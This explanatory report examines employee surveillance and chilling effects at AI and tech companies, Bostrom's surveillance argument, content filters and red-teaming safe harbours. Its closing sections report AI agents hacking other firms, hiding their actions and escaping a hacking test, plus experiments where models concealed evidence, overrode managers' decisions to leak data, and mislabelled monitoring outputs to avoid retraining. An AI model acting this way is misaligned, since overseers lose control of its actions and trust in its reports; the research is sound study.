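The risk also differs greatly between people. Suppose that signing would raise an employee's chance of dismissal from 10% to 12%. If losing the job would cost one engineer $20,000 in pay before the next job starts, signing has an expected cost of $400. A colleague who would have to leave the country might put the loss at $300,000, for an expected cost of $6,000. Visa holders are also worried at Google's parent company, Alphabet, where the union is asking for protections for them.

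The signatures amount to about 2% of the roughly 80,000 employees Meta had before the layoffs. The share among employees whose computers ran the software must be higher if most signers worked in the United States. Neither figure measures how many people objected, because employees who did not sign may have approved of the programme, never seen the petition or been afraid to sign. A breakdown of signers by seniority and immigration status would help to distinguish these reasons, but nobody has published one. If most people signed after 20 May, when they knew they had survived the first round of cuts, the petition would be weaker evidence of courage under threat, although Meta was reportedly planning more cuts.

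The London organiser changed their name on internal platforms to "Union Rep", but asked Bansal for anonymity because they feared reprisal. They also faced less risk because they worked outside the country where Meta was recording computers. Visible organisers may make it easier for cautious colleagues to join, as Penney's theory of conformity would predict. A rising count of signatures could do the same by showing that objecting has become normal.

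### Whether staff wrote or searched differently

No published evidence shows that Meta's employees changed what they wrote or searched for because of the software. The only recorded changes are acts of resistance. heise online reports that some employees repeatedly ignored the consent prompt and that others found ways to disable the program in their device settings. Staff also kept criticising the programme on Meta's internal platforms, where executives could read their posts.

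This is evidence that employees did not fall silent in general, but it does little to show whether some held back some of their criticism. Reporters can quote the employee who called Bosworth callous, but not one who decided against sending a similar comment. Employees who followed Bosworth's advice and stopped reading personal email at work would have moved that correspondence elsewhere, not given it up. If they also began to discuss doubts about a product only on their own phones, Meta would have lost information it needed.

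Meta could investigate this better than any outsider. Because the software ran only on computers in the United States, the company could compare how often American and European employees posted criticism or reported faults before and after April. Employees in both places faced the layoffs, so the comparison would remove some of the layoffs' effect. It would still be imperfect, because Europeans write to American colleagues whose screens the software recorded, and counting posts would not show whether people had softened their criticism. The keystroke recordings might show how often people deleted a criticism before sending it, but using them this way would break Meta's promise to use them only for training.

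## OpenAI's search for leakers and dissent among its staff

In February 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's security team uses a special version of its chatbot, ChatGPT, to trace leaks of confidential information and identify employees who talk to journalists.

The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes what OpenAI's security team does when a news article about the company's internal affairs appears. The team gives the text to the model, which can access internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The model looks for files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them.

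The account comes from one anonymous source. The public does not know whether the tool has ever identified a leaker, how often the team uses it, or what happens to the people it suggests. The Decoder thinks the tool may be built on an internal AI agent that OpenAI's engineers have described, which answers employees' questions using Slack messages and Google Docs. If so, any company with a similar assistant could search for leakers without buying much new software.

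According to Palazzolo's original headline, the tool compares news articles with access logs. A log of who opened a file lists far fewer people than a record of who had permission to open it, but it omits anyone who heard about the contents from a colleague.

The search starts from a news article, so a warning that an employee sends only to a regulator would not trigger it. But the method cannot distinguish a leak that helps a competitor from whistleblowing, in which an insider discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Employees also cannot see what else the security team asks the model to look for.

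### Three leaked files

Suppose a company has 2,000 staff, and three news articles draw on three internal files. The logs show that 300 people opened the first file, 120 the second and 80 the third. If opening one file makes a person no more likely to open another, the number of innocent people expected to have opened all three is about

2,000 × (300 ÷ 2,000) × (120 ÷ 2,000) × (80 ÷ 2,000) = 0.72

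The first two files alone would leave about 18 people, so the third narrows the search a great deal. The expected number of innocent people who opened all three files is 0.72, and there is about a 51% chance that at least one did. If the leaker also opened all three, a person picked at random from everyone who did is the leaker about 71% of the time.

The result is much worse if colleagues read the same files. Suppose 40 of the people who opened each file belong to one team that needed all three for its work. The totals in the logs are the same as before, but at least 40 people now match, and each has at most about a one in 40 chance of being the leaker. If the files concern a dangerous model, that team probably includes the people who understand the danger best, so suspicion falls on the staff whose warnings the company most needs.

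Restricting access to files makes the search more precise. If half as many people could open each file, the expected number of chance matches would fall from 0.72 to 0.09. But it also makes whistleblowers easier to identify, because if only eight people can open a file, there are eight suspects when it leaks.

### How often a flag would be right

A model that reads messages could go further and flag people who seem likely to have leaked, for example because they complained about a project shortly before an article appeared. Suppose four of the 2,000 staff are leakers, and the model flags 90% of them and 2% of everyone else.

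| | People | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Leakers | 4 | 3.6 |
| Everyone else | 1,996 | 39.9 |
| Total | 2,000 | 43.5 |

Only about 8% of the flags (3.6 of 43.5) are correct, even though the model seems accurate, because innocent staff outnumber leakers by 499 to one. For half of the flags to be correct, the model could wrongly flag no more than 0.18% of innocent staff.

A second check with the same accuracy would raise the share of correct flags to about 80% if its errors were independent of the first check's. Independence is unlikely if both rely on the same logs and messages, because both would likely flag someone whose job involves reading sensitive files and complaining about them.

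Leakers can also adapt. If half of them learned to leave no trace, for instance by getting information in conversation, the model would catch 1.8 leakers instead of 3.6, and only about 4% of its flags would be correct. Innocent staff have no reason to take these precautions, so they would keep setting off false alarms.

These rates are invented, and OpenAI has published none of its own. How much fear false alarms cause depends largely on how the security team handles them. Few people will hear of the flags if the team quietly discards most of them after a brief check. But if it questions everyone on the list, about 40 innocent people will learn that an ordinary complaint can lead to an interview, and they will probably tell their colleagues.

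### Why OpenAI guards its secrets

OpenAI has good reasons to protect its information. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run the model without OpenAI's safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI tightened its security after accusations that the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had used its models to develop its own. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, the company introduced biometric access controls and kept internal systems offline unless they were explicitly approved to connect to the internet. Staff could open only the projects they were cleared for, a practice called "information tenting". OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment and not a response to any one incident.

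An OpenAI engineer was arrested on 9 October 2026 for allegedly hiding an audio recorder at the company. The US Department of Justice announced the charge four days later in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), an article on Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks AI incidents, summarises the complaint. According to that summary, OpenAI staff found the recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Security cameras had filmed the engineer near the room, which he was not authorised to enter. He had also allegedly used an internal tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars. These are allegations, and the engineer is presumed innocent.

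If the allegations are true, monitoring had a clear benefit in this case. The camera footage and the record of questions to the internal tool helped investigators connect a person to the device, and fear of such records might deter other spies without discouraging anything useful. A search that starts from news articles would not have helped, because a spy's employer has no reason to publish what it learns. The case supports cameras, access controls and logs of unusual queries more than it supports reading employees' messages to find a journalist's source.

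Staff had themselves complained about weak security for years. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter, who said employees had raised concerns with senior leaders and the board, in some cases before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

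OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights. In August 2026, according to one of the sources, an executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. That suggests the complaints had merit. It also means that dissent can help security, since a company that frightens its critics may not hear about security weaknesses.

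### The price of criticism

In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and declined to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticizing the company even without revealing secrets. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. After the press reported the terms, OpenAI said it would release former employees from them.

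OpenAI could enforce this rule without AI monitoring because public criticism is easy to notice. People who signed and kept quiet left no public trace, unlike Kokotajlo, who became known by refusing to sign. Jacob Hilton, another former employee, credited OpenAI for changing the policy but warned that staff "may still fear other forms of retaliation", including dismissal and lawsuits, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

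Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) that staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) faced a "chilling effect". He said the communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. This is one former employee's view, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

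In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. The signatories argued that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring them. The Hill reported that they asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks and to support "a culture of open criticism". OpenAI responded that it valued debate and had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

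Critics noted that the signatories gave few details of the dangers they had seen. Confidentiality agreements may have kept them from saying more, or they may have had general worries and no specific incident to report. The letter is therefore good evidence that some insiders felt constrained, but it offers little evidence about what the public was missing.

### Dismissals with two explanations

Since 2024 OpenAI has dismissed several people who had raised concerns. It says that it had other reasons.

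| Dismissed | What they had done before | OpenAI's position | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Sent the board a memo about weak security | He leaked information, and the memo was unrelated | The information was not confidential |
| A senior safety executive, January 2026 | Objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns | She discriminated against a male employee | She denies it |
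| Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, autumn 2026 | Spoke publicly about safety | They mishandled sensitive information | They deny misconduct |

The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that the company dismissed Aschenbrenner and his colleague Pavel Izmailov. thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI #8* gives Aschenbrenner's account, in which OpenAI admonished him for going to the board and told him he would not have lost his job if not for the memo. According to Digital Trends, a spokesperson told the New York Times that the dismissal had nothing to do with the memo. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody outside the company can prove or disprove retaliation in the January case.

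Timing alone is weak evidence of retaliation, because safety staff raise concerns as part of their job. If half of them do so in any three-month period, half of those the company dismisses for unrelated reasons will have raised a concern in the three months before. But colleagues who see a dismissal follow a concern may become more cautious whether or not the company retaliated.

OpenAI dismissed three researchers in autumn 2026 and said an investigation had confirmed violations of its policies (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the three allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had helped investigate a breach of Hugging Face, a company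 that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's own agents.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) describes a letter the three published in reply. They denied leaking to The Information or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. According to the letter, Korbak believed that company policy allowed close contact with outside safety evaluators, and Balesni kept managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material. The letter also says that OpenAI was still developing its policies on the Hugging Face incident "in real time". If so, the researchers faced the kind of unclear rules that Schauer thought would make people avoid even permitted conduct.

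Wang's account concerns error reporting. She says that OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email for recruiting, and that nobody acted when she asked the IT department to remove that access. By her account, she later opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive "within minutes", and OpenAI cited her access to the email as the reason for dismissing her. An airline pilot who reported an honest mistake that quickly would expect some protection. If Wang's version is complete, her former colleagues have reason to close such an email and say nothing. OpenAI, however, describes a "pattern of misconduct" that goes beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group.

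The company also denied retaliation, writing in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI did not tell reporters which policies the three had broken. It may have legal reasons for discretion, and a full explanation could reveal more of what it wants to protect. But staff who do not know what their colleagues did wrong cannot tell which contacts with outside researchers are still safe. An independent reviewer could examine the evidence in confidence and publish the rule that the researchers broke, or report that they broke none.

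The letter says that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is plausible, but its writers are a party to the dispute, and no survey of OpenAI's staff has tested the claim. There are also no reports that the security team used its version of ChatGPT in this case. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers.

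### The 84 days before Australia heard

Outsiders depended on OpenAI and its staff to learn about some of its AI agents' misbehaviour in 2026. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that over the summer the agents hacked into other companies, communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to hide what they had done. In the Hugging Face breach, a model escaped from a test of its hacking abilities through a previously unknown software flaw.

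In another case, on 18 June, a model researching healthcare costs entered restricted parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian agency responsible 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

The breach seems to have been limited. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that the model reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that neither side has found evidence that it accessed patients' records. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the model had also written files to a government server, which investigators were still examining.

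The dates alone don't show what caused the delay. OpenAI may not have noticed the breach until shortly before reporting it, which would be a failure of monitoring. An engineer may have noticed it and been afraid to report it, which would be a chilling effect. Or staff may have reported it promptly to managers who then waited.

There is some evidence that fear was not the main problem at OpenAI more generally. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. Like those who complained about security, these employees had spoken up inside the company. Protecting employees from retaliation does little good if managers can ignore what they say.

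The Medicare case also shows how leaking and whistleblowing can overlap. Suppose an engineer had known about the breach in July and told a journalist. Australia would have learned of it about two months earlier, but the engineer would have disclosed confidential information without permission. The journalist's article would have been the kind of text that the security team reportedly gives to its version of ChatGPT.

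### Open letters in 2026

Many employees of AI companies did speak in public in 2026. On 28 July, staff at several of them published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. The copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Of the total, 867 gave their names.

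Staff did not have to defy management to sign the letter, though their signatures seem to contradict the idea that they are afraid. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive were among the signatories. The letter shows that staff can publicly take a controversial position on AI policy when their leaders share it, but it provides little evidence of whether they can criticise those leaders.

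Even so, almost a quarter of the signatories stayed anonymous. The table compares this with two other letters.

| Letter | Relation to employers | Signatures | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A Right to Warn", June 2024 | Criticised AI companies' secrecy | 13 | 46% |
| Letter supporting Anthropic, early 2026 | Backed a competitor in a dispute with the US defence secretary | Over 450 | About 50% |
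| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Several companies' leaders signed or supported it | 1,134 | 24% |

The figures for the second letter come from Engadget, which reported that almost 400 of the signatories were current Google employees and the rest were current OpenAI employees. More people gave their names when their leaders agreed with them, as both Schauer's and Penney's theories would predict. But the comparison is rough, because the first letter had only 13 signatories, some of whom had already left their companies, and people may hide their names for reasons unrelated to their employer, such as online abuse or a pending visa application.

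Like the Meta petition, the lists also leave out anyone who was too afraid to sign. A confidential survey could estimate their number by asking staff whether they had seen each letter, agreed with it and signed it.

### Speaking out and leaving

Two of the year's most prominent critics had resigned. In early September Jacob Coxon, who had also done research at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and posted his reasons on X. He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and "gambling with our lives". Lau and colleagues report that the post went viral.

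David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public about a month later. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic, Robinson argued that the company's "culture is broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

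Both men criticised their former employers under their own names and reached a wide audience. This is evidence that AI companies cannot silence everyone, and it suggests that the non-disparagement dispute of 2024 did not deter later critics. But neither case shows that an employee could have written the same thing and kept their job.

Other named critics, including Kokotajlo, also spoke out after leaving OpenAI. Will DePue resigned in April, before writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". In Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, 12 former employees asked the federal court to hear their views on OpenAI's nonprofit mission, according to Fortune.

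Balesni, Korbak and Wang are a partial exception. In September, while still employed at OpenAI, all three posted on X, either calling on AI companies to slow down or highlighting safety concerns. Altman also supported a slowdown that month, so their posts may not have put them at odds with management. They openly criticized OpenAI itself only after it dismissed them.

This pattern may also have causes other than fear. People who strongly disagree with a company are more likely to leave it, so its harshest critics would tend to be former employees even if nobody punished dissent. Journalists also pay more attention to a resignation than to an internal memo. And current employees may reasonably prefer to argue in private, as the people who warned OpenAI's board about security did, because they can cite confidential details and still influence the decision.

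It is still a problem if the public hears mostly from employees who leave. They know only what happened up to their last day, and that knowledge goes out of date quickly in this industry. Their warnings also come too late to stop a launch that happened while they were deciding whether to resign. People who cannot afford to resign may never speak.

Current employees who want to inform the public and keep their jobs can talk to reporters anonymously. People evidently kept doing so after February 2026, since the reports on ignored warnings and weak security relied partly on unnamed sources, some of whom may still work at OpenAI. The leak search, if it exists as described, has therefore not stopped all leaks, though nobody outside the company can tell how many it has prevented.

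## Monitoring researchers to prevent catastrophic misuse

The strongest argument for even closer surveillance is that it could prevent mass death, whereas a company that searches its employees' messages for leakers is mostly protecting commercial secrets. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued that some future discovery might let a few people devastate civilisation, and that only near-universal surveillance could reliably stop them. He did not conclude that governments should build such a system, but if the argument is sound, a chilling effect on research might be worth accepting.

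### The easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons turned out grey partly by luck, because they require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Suppose that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. The argument for surveillance then goes as follows:

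1. If technology keeps advancing, someone may discover a way for individuals or small groups to cause mass destruction with ordinary materials.
2. In any large population, a few people would use it, even at great cost to themselves.
3. Secrecy, control of materials and the threat of punishment would not stop all of them.
4. Police today cannot reliably intercept a small group before it acts.
5. Governments would therefore need the ability to watch everyone in real time. Building it would take years, and the warning might last only days, so they would have to build it in advance.

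Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. To prevent it, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI interprets the recordings and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. If the system cost $140 per person per year, covering the world would cost about $1.1 trillion annually.

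### Whether such a discovery is likely

Bostrom leaves open whether there is a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that there is none. The most worrying example comes from biology. If five people with some skill could spend a year making a pathogen that killed billions, civilisation would probably survive only a few years without better policing.

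The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that nobody had produced a data series showing small groups becoming more destructive over time, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He also warned against basing policy on extreme and very unlikely cases. The lack of such data is a fair objection to claims that the danger is already growing, but a weaker objection to the possibility of a black ball, which would by definition break with the past. However, nobody can estimate the probability of a danger without precedent, and Bostrom accepts that the case for surveillance is only as strong as that probability.

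The argument also applies less directly to AI researchers than to biologists. Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligent AI in a different category, where a few powerful organisations have incentives to risk everyone else's lives. Watching ordinary citizens would not remove those incentives. But the original argument applies when AI helps an individual make a weapon, and it supports monitoring the people who use AI models as well as those who build them.

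### How reliable the surveillance would have to be

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if it were easy, whatever the punishment. That would be roughly 10,000 people worldwide. The figure is a guess, although the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

Halving the number of such people would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%, in Bostrom's estimate, because nobody knows how many attackers a disaster would require. Suppose the number is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, between 100 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 10,000. If 10,000 people are willing to attack, disaster follows in every case. Reducing them to 5,000 prevents it only if it takes more than 5,000, and the chance of that is

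log₁₀(10,000 ÷ 5,000) ÷ 4 = 7.5%

The same calculation works for police who stop a given share of attackers.

| Attackers stopped | Attackers left | Reduction in the risk of devastation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 8% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 25% |
| 99% | 100 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 75% |

This explains why the argument leads to surveillance of everyone and not just to better detective work. It also exposes a weakness, since a system that missed only one attacker in a thousand would still leave a quarter of the risk.

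False alarms would be a problem too. Bostrom suggests that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would accept the imprisonment of a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 10,000 plotters in a world of 8 billion people, that ratio would allow up to a million innocent prisoners. Even a test that caught every plotter would exceed this limit if it wrongly flagged more than one innocent person in 8,000.

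Many of the people wrongly flagged would probably be scientists. A laboratory developing a vaccine may spend most of a year growing the same virus as an attacker, with the same equipment. Bostrom acknowledges that intercepting an attack depends on distinguishing dangerous preparations from activities that society wants to allow. If the dangerous discovery were new, the software would have few examples to learn from, and the work that most resembled an attack could be research into defenses.

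More limited measures avoid some of these difficulties. Bostrom proposes background checks in certain laboratories, better tracking of materials, and a few closely monitored companies that would make DNA to order so customers don't need their own machines. These measures cover only some possible black balls, but they involve thousands of laboratories instead of billions of people. Bostrom also proposes better whistleblower systems, which universal surveillance could undermine because a technician who wants to report a careless colleague needs to talk to someone in confidence.

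### What privacy contributes to discovery

The legal scholar Julie Cohen argued in *What Privacy Is For* (2013) that innovation needs room for tinkering and play. On this view, a society that makes its members transparent and predictable gradually discourages the behaviour that leads to inventions. Neil Richards's *Intellectual Privacy* (2008) is about reading, thinking and private conversation. People try out ideas in private before they are ready to defend them, so a reader who expects to be watched may stick to mainstream ideas.

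Both arguments are plausible, but the evidence for them is patchy. The curtains in the Chinese phone factory shielded workers from managers who could interrupt them, and a silent camera might have less effect. Observation also deters experiments mainly when failure is penalised. A panopticon that ignored everything except mass murder would penalise very few scientists, but it could still deter those who doubted that its scope was so limited.

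In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill defended "experiments of living", in which people try unusual ways of life and others can see how they turn out. He still allowed society to prevent harm to others. For poisons, he accepted having sellers record the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose, but he objected to requiring a doctor's certificate, which would make lawful purchases expensive and sometimes impossible. Mill's view would allow a register of DNA orders but not a requirement that every customer wear a camera.

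A harder problem for the panopticon is that it could prevent changes in law and morals. In the essay *We Should All Have Something to Hide* (2013), the cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike asked how people could have decided to legalise marijuana or same-sex relationships if perfect enforcement had kept anyone from trying them. Bostrom's partial answer is that stabilising civilisation requires only the power to suppress acts that more than 99% of the population strongly oppose.

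But the margin under the 99% rule can be thin. In 1958 Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people, which many states prohibited. That year Richard and Mildred Loving married in Washington and went home to Virginia, where the police arrested them. Their case led the Supreme Court to strike down such laws in 1967. If the police had been able to prevent every offence, they would have prevented the marriage, and there would have been no defendants to challenge the law. Cameras that can detect a bomb could also be used to detect a forbidden couple, so the rule would depend entirely on the people who control the system.

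### Bostrom's caveats and safeguards

Bostrom concedes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority impose its views. He adds that people who think everything they do is on the record might become "more guarded and blandly conventional". He does not judge in the paper whether these harms outweigh the benefits, and he says that it hardly discusses the downsides.

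It does suggest ways to reduce them. The system could require permission from several independent bodies before operating, and it could reveal only the information needed for a particular decision. A government could also build the system and leave it on standby. Bostrom adds that building one carefully in calm times might prevent a cruder one from being built in a panic.

Shared control resembles the airlines' use of a gatekeeper, except that citizens could not withdraw from it, as pilots' unions could from theirs. Keeping the system on standby would do little to reduce the chilling effect, because nobody wearing the tag could tell whether it was on. The argument therefore gives a good reason to monitor certain laboratories and materials closely, but it would justify universal surveillance only if a black ball were fairly likely, narrower measures would miss it, and the system were far more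 reliable than any police force has been.

### Filters for biology and hacking

AI companies already do a narrower kind of preventive monitoring. Their software scans users' requests and the model's answers, and can block those that might help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer. The company may also close the user's account. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that one set of filters cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. The filters raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by only 0.38 percentage points.

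Monitoring probably flags virologists much more often than ordinary users, who rarely ask how a virus infects cells. Security researchers face the same problem, since testing a company's defences can require the same code as an attack.

As a rough calculation, suppose 100,000 biologists use a model, and in a year the filter makes 5% of them lose a day's work worth $400 each, or $2 million in total. If the filter lowers the chance of an attack that would kill a million people by one in 100,000, it saves ten lives on average, at $200,000 each, which is cheap by the standards of most safety regulation. If it lowers the chance by only one in ten million, each life saved costs $20 million. These figures leave out any treatment that a blocked biologist would have discovered. Whether the filter is worthwhile therefore depends on how much it reduces the chance of an attack and on the value of the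 lost treatments, neither of which anyone can measure well.

Letting verified professionals past the filter would obstruct less legitimate work, but some restrictions apply to everyone. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking, even if the information is available elsewhere online. When it is, historians, school security advisers and determined attackers can all still find it, so the restriction is most likely to hinder an attacker who acts on impulse.

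### A safe harbour for outside researchers

Independent researchers who look for dangers that AI companies have missed often have to request what the companies' rules forbid. Their work includes red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that companies make two voluntary commitments to these researchers. A legal safe harbour would protect them from lawsuits if they acted in good faith and followed established practice for disclosing security flaws. A technical safe harbour would keep companies from closing researchers' accounts for this work.

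The proposal grew out of its authors' experience of testing AI models. They reported that some researchers feared suspension or legal action for testing models or publishing the results. This is good evidence that the fear existed, but it doesn't show how many studies people abandoned because of it.

The most important condition in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* concerns who decides what counts as good faith. Meta and Anthropic had reserved that decision for themselves, so a researcher with an embarrassing finding would depend on the judgement of the company it embarrassed. An outside reviewer could make the promise of a safe harbor more credible.

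Companies have since opened some ways for outsiders to test their safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered rewards of up to $25,000 for jailbreaks that defeated their biological safeguards. OpenAI chose the participants and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. Such programmes find real faults, but they offer little to researchers who want to study a different problem and publish their results.

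In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt AI safety researchers from the ban on circumventing digital locks, reasoning that their difficulties came mainly from AI companies' control over their own platforms. If so, researchers need protection against account closure at least as much as protection against lawsuits.

### When an AI company calls the police

A filter that refuses a request can't stop the user from carrying out a plan. On 21 September 2026, British Columbia and a local school board sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge. They allege that OpenAI flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and chose not to tell the police. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, notes that no court has applied a duty to warn to an AI company and that every claim in the case remains untested.

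OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or over two a day. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. OpenAI plans to start publishing regular reports in early 2027. To judge the practice, readers would need to know how many chats reviewers considered, how many referrals the police found credible, and how many led police to visit someone who posed no threat.

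Even those figures would omit the chilling effect. Someone troubled by violent thoughts might tell a chatbot before telling a doctor. If they expect it to alert the police, they may tell nobody, and the company loses its chance to direct them to help. Novelists and researchers who study violence also have reason to be careful about what they ask a chatbot.

The lawsuit gives OpenAI a reason to refer too many people, because a family can sue over a warning that never came, while a person who never asked for help has no obvious claim. A published threshold, such as a named target together with a plan, would give users a better idea of what they can safely say.

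### AI models that report people

An AI agent with access to someone's files can find evidence of wrongdoing that nobody asked it to look for. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) tested what models do in such situations. The people and companies were fictional, and the team searched for scenarios that would produce bad behaviour.

In one scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of Marcus, a founder who was closing a start-up and had paid himself $35,000. In one run, the model first helped Marcus send investors a misleading notice. After finding stronger evidence, it passed facts from the laptop to the lawyer handling the closure. Marcus told it to stop, but it later warned investors not to rely on the notice. Yet in 13 of 20 runs of the scenario, GPT-5.5 created or changed company records in ways that could hide evidence against Marcus. A user could not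 predict whether the model would report evidence of wrongdoing or help hide it.

Another scenario was set in a fictional safety team at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.5, under the name Atlas, found records suggesting that a new model had failed a safety test that the company was about to report as passed. Atlas raised this with managers, who reviewed it and stood by the result. Atlas then tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. Atlas gave the evidence to Jenny, a hesitant junior researcher, and helped her write a question to outside experts that would not look like whistleblowing.

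Lynch and colleagues ran a revised version of this scenario 20 times on each of 13 models. The models sent confidential information outside the company without permission in 9 of the 260 runs (3.5%), and no model did so more than three times. Twenty runs per model are too few to rank the models, because zero leaks in 20 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

OpenAI's rules for its models forbid "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality". Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should prefer raising concerns or declining to continue over drastic action. *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues instead for training models inside companies to report misconduct, because they can read the files and Slack messages that contain the evidence. The proposal has some appeal at a company whose managers ignore warnings, but a model can misread what it finds. In a test described in *why did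 my model do that*, a model asked to improve a company's funding email sometimes added a warning to investors that the main client used the product for surveillance.

These experiments tested models, not the people who work with them. Still, an employee who knows that an assistant might contact a lawyer or an investor has an obvious reason to hide half-formed worries and admissions of error from it. The assistant would resemble a Stasi informer more than a camera, because employees would work alongside it and it could also report on them. Having it send its reports to one named person inside the company, who would check them before anyone else saw them, would probably do less damage than letting it write to outsiders.

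AI monitors may also report inaccurately because of how their reports will be used. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which another AI had refused an instruction, such as to help maintain a system for surveillance of citizens. The correct label was always "non-compliant". Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time when told that the correct one would be used to train future models not to refuse in such cases. The error rate fell to 17% when the other label would lead to that training instead. A stricter definition of compliance reduced the 86% rate to 7%, though the model then often declined to give any label. Bostrom's panopticon would need far more dependable software than the model tested here.

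### Evaluators inside AI companies

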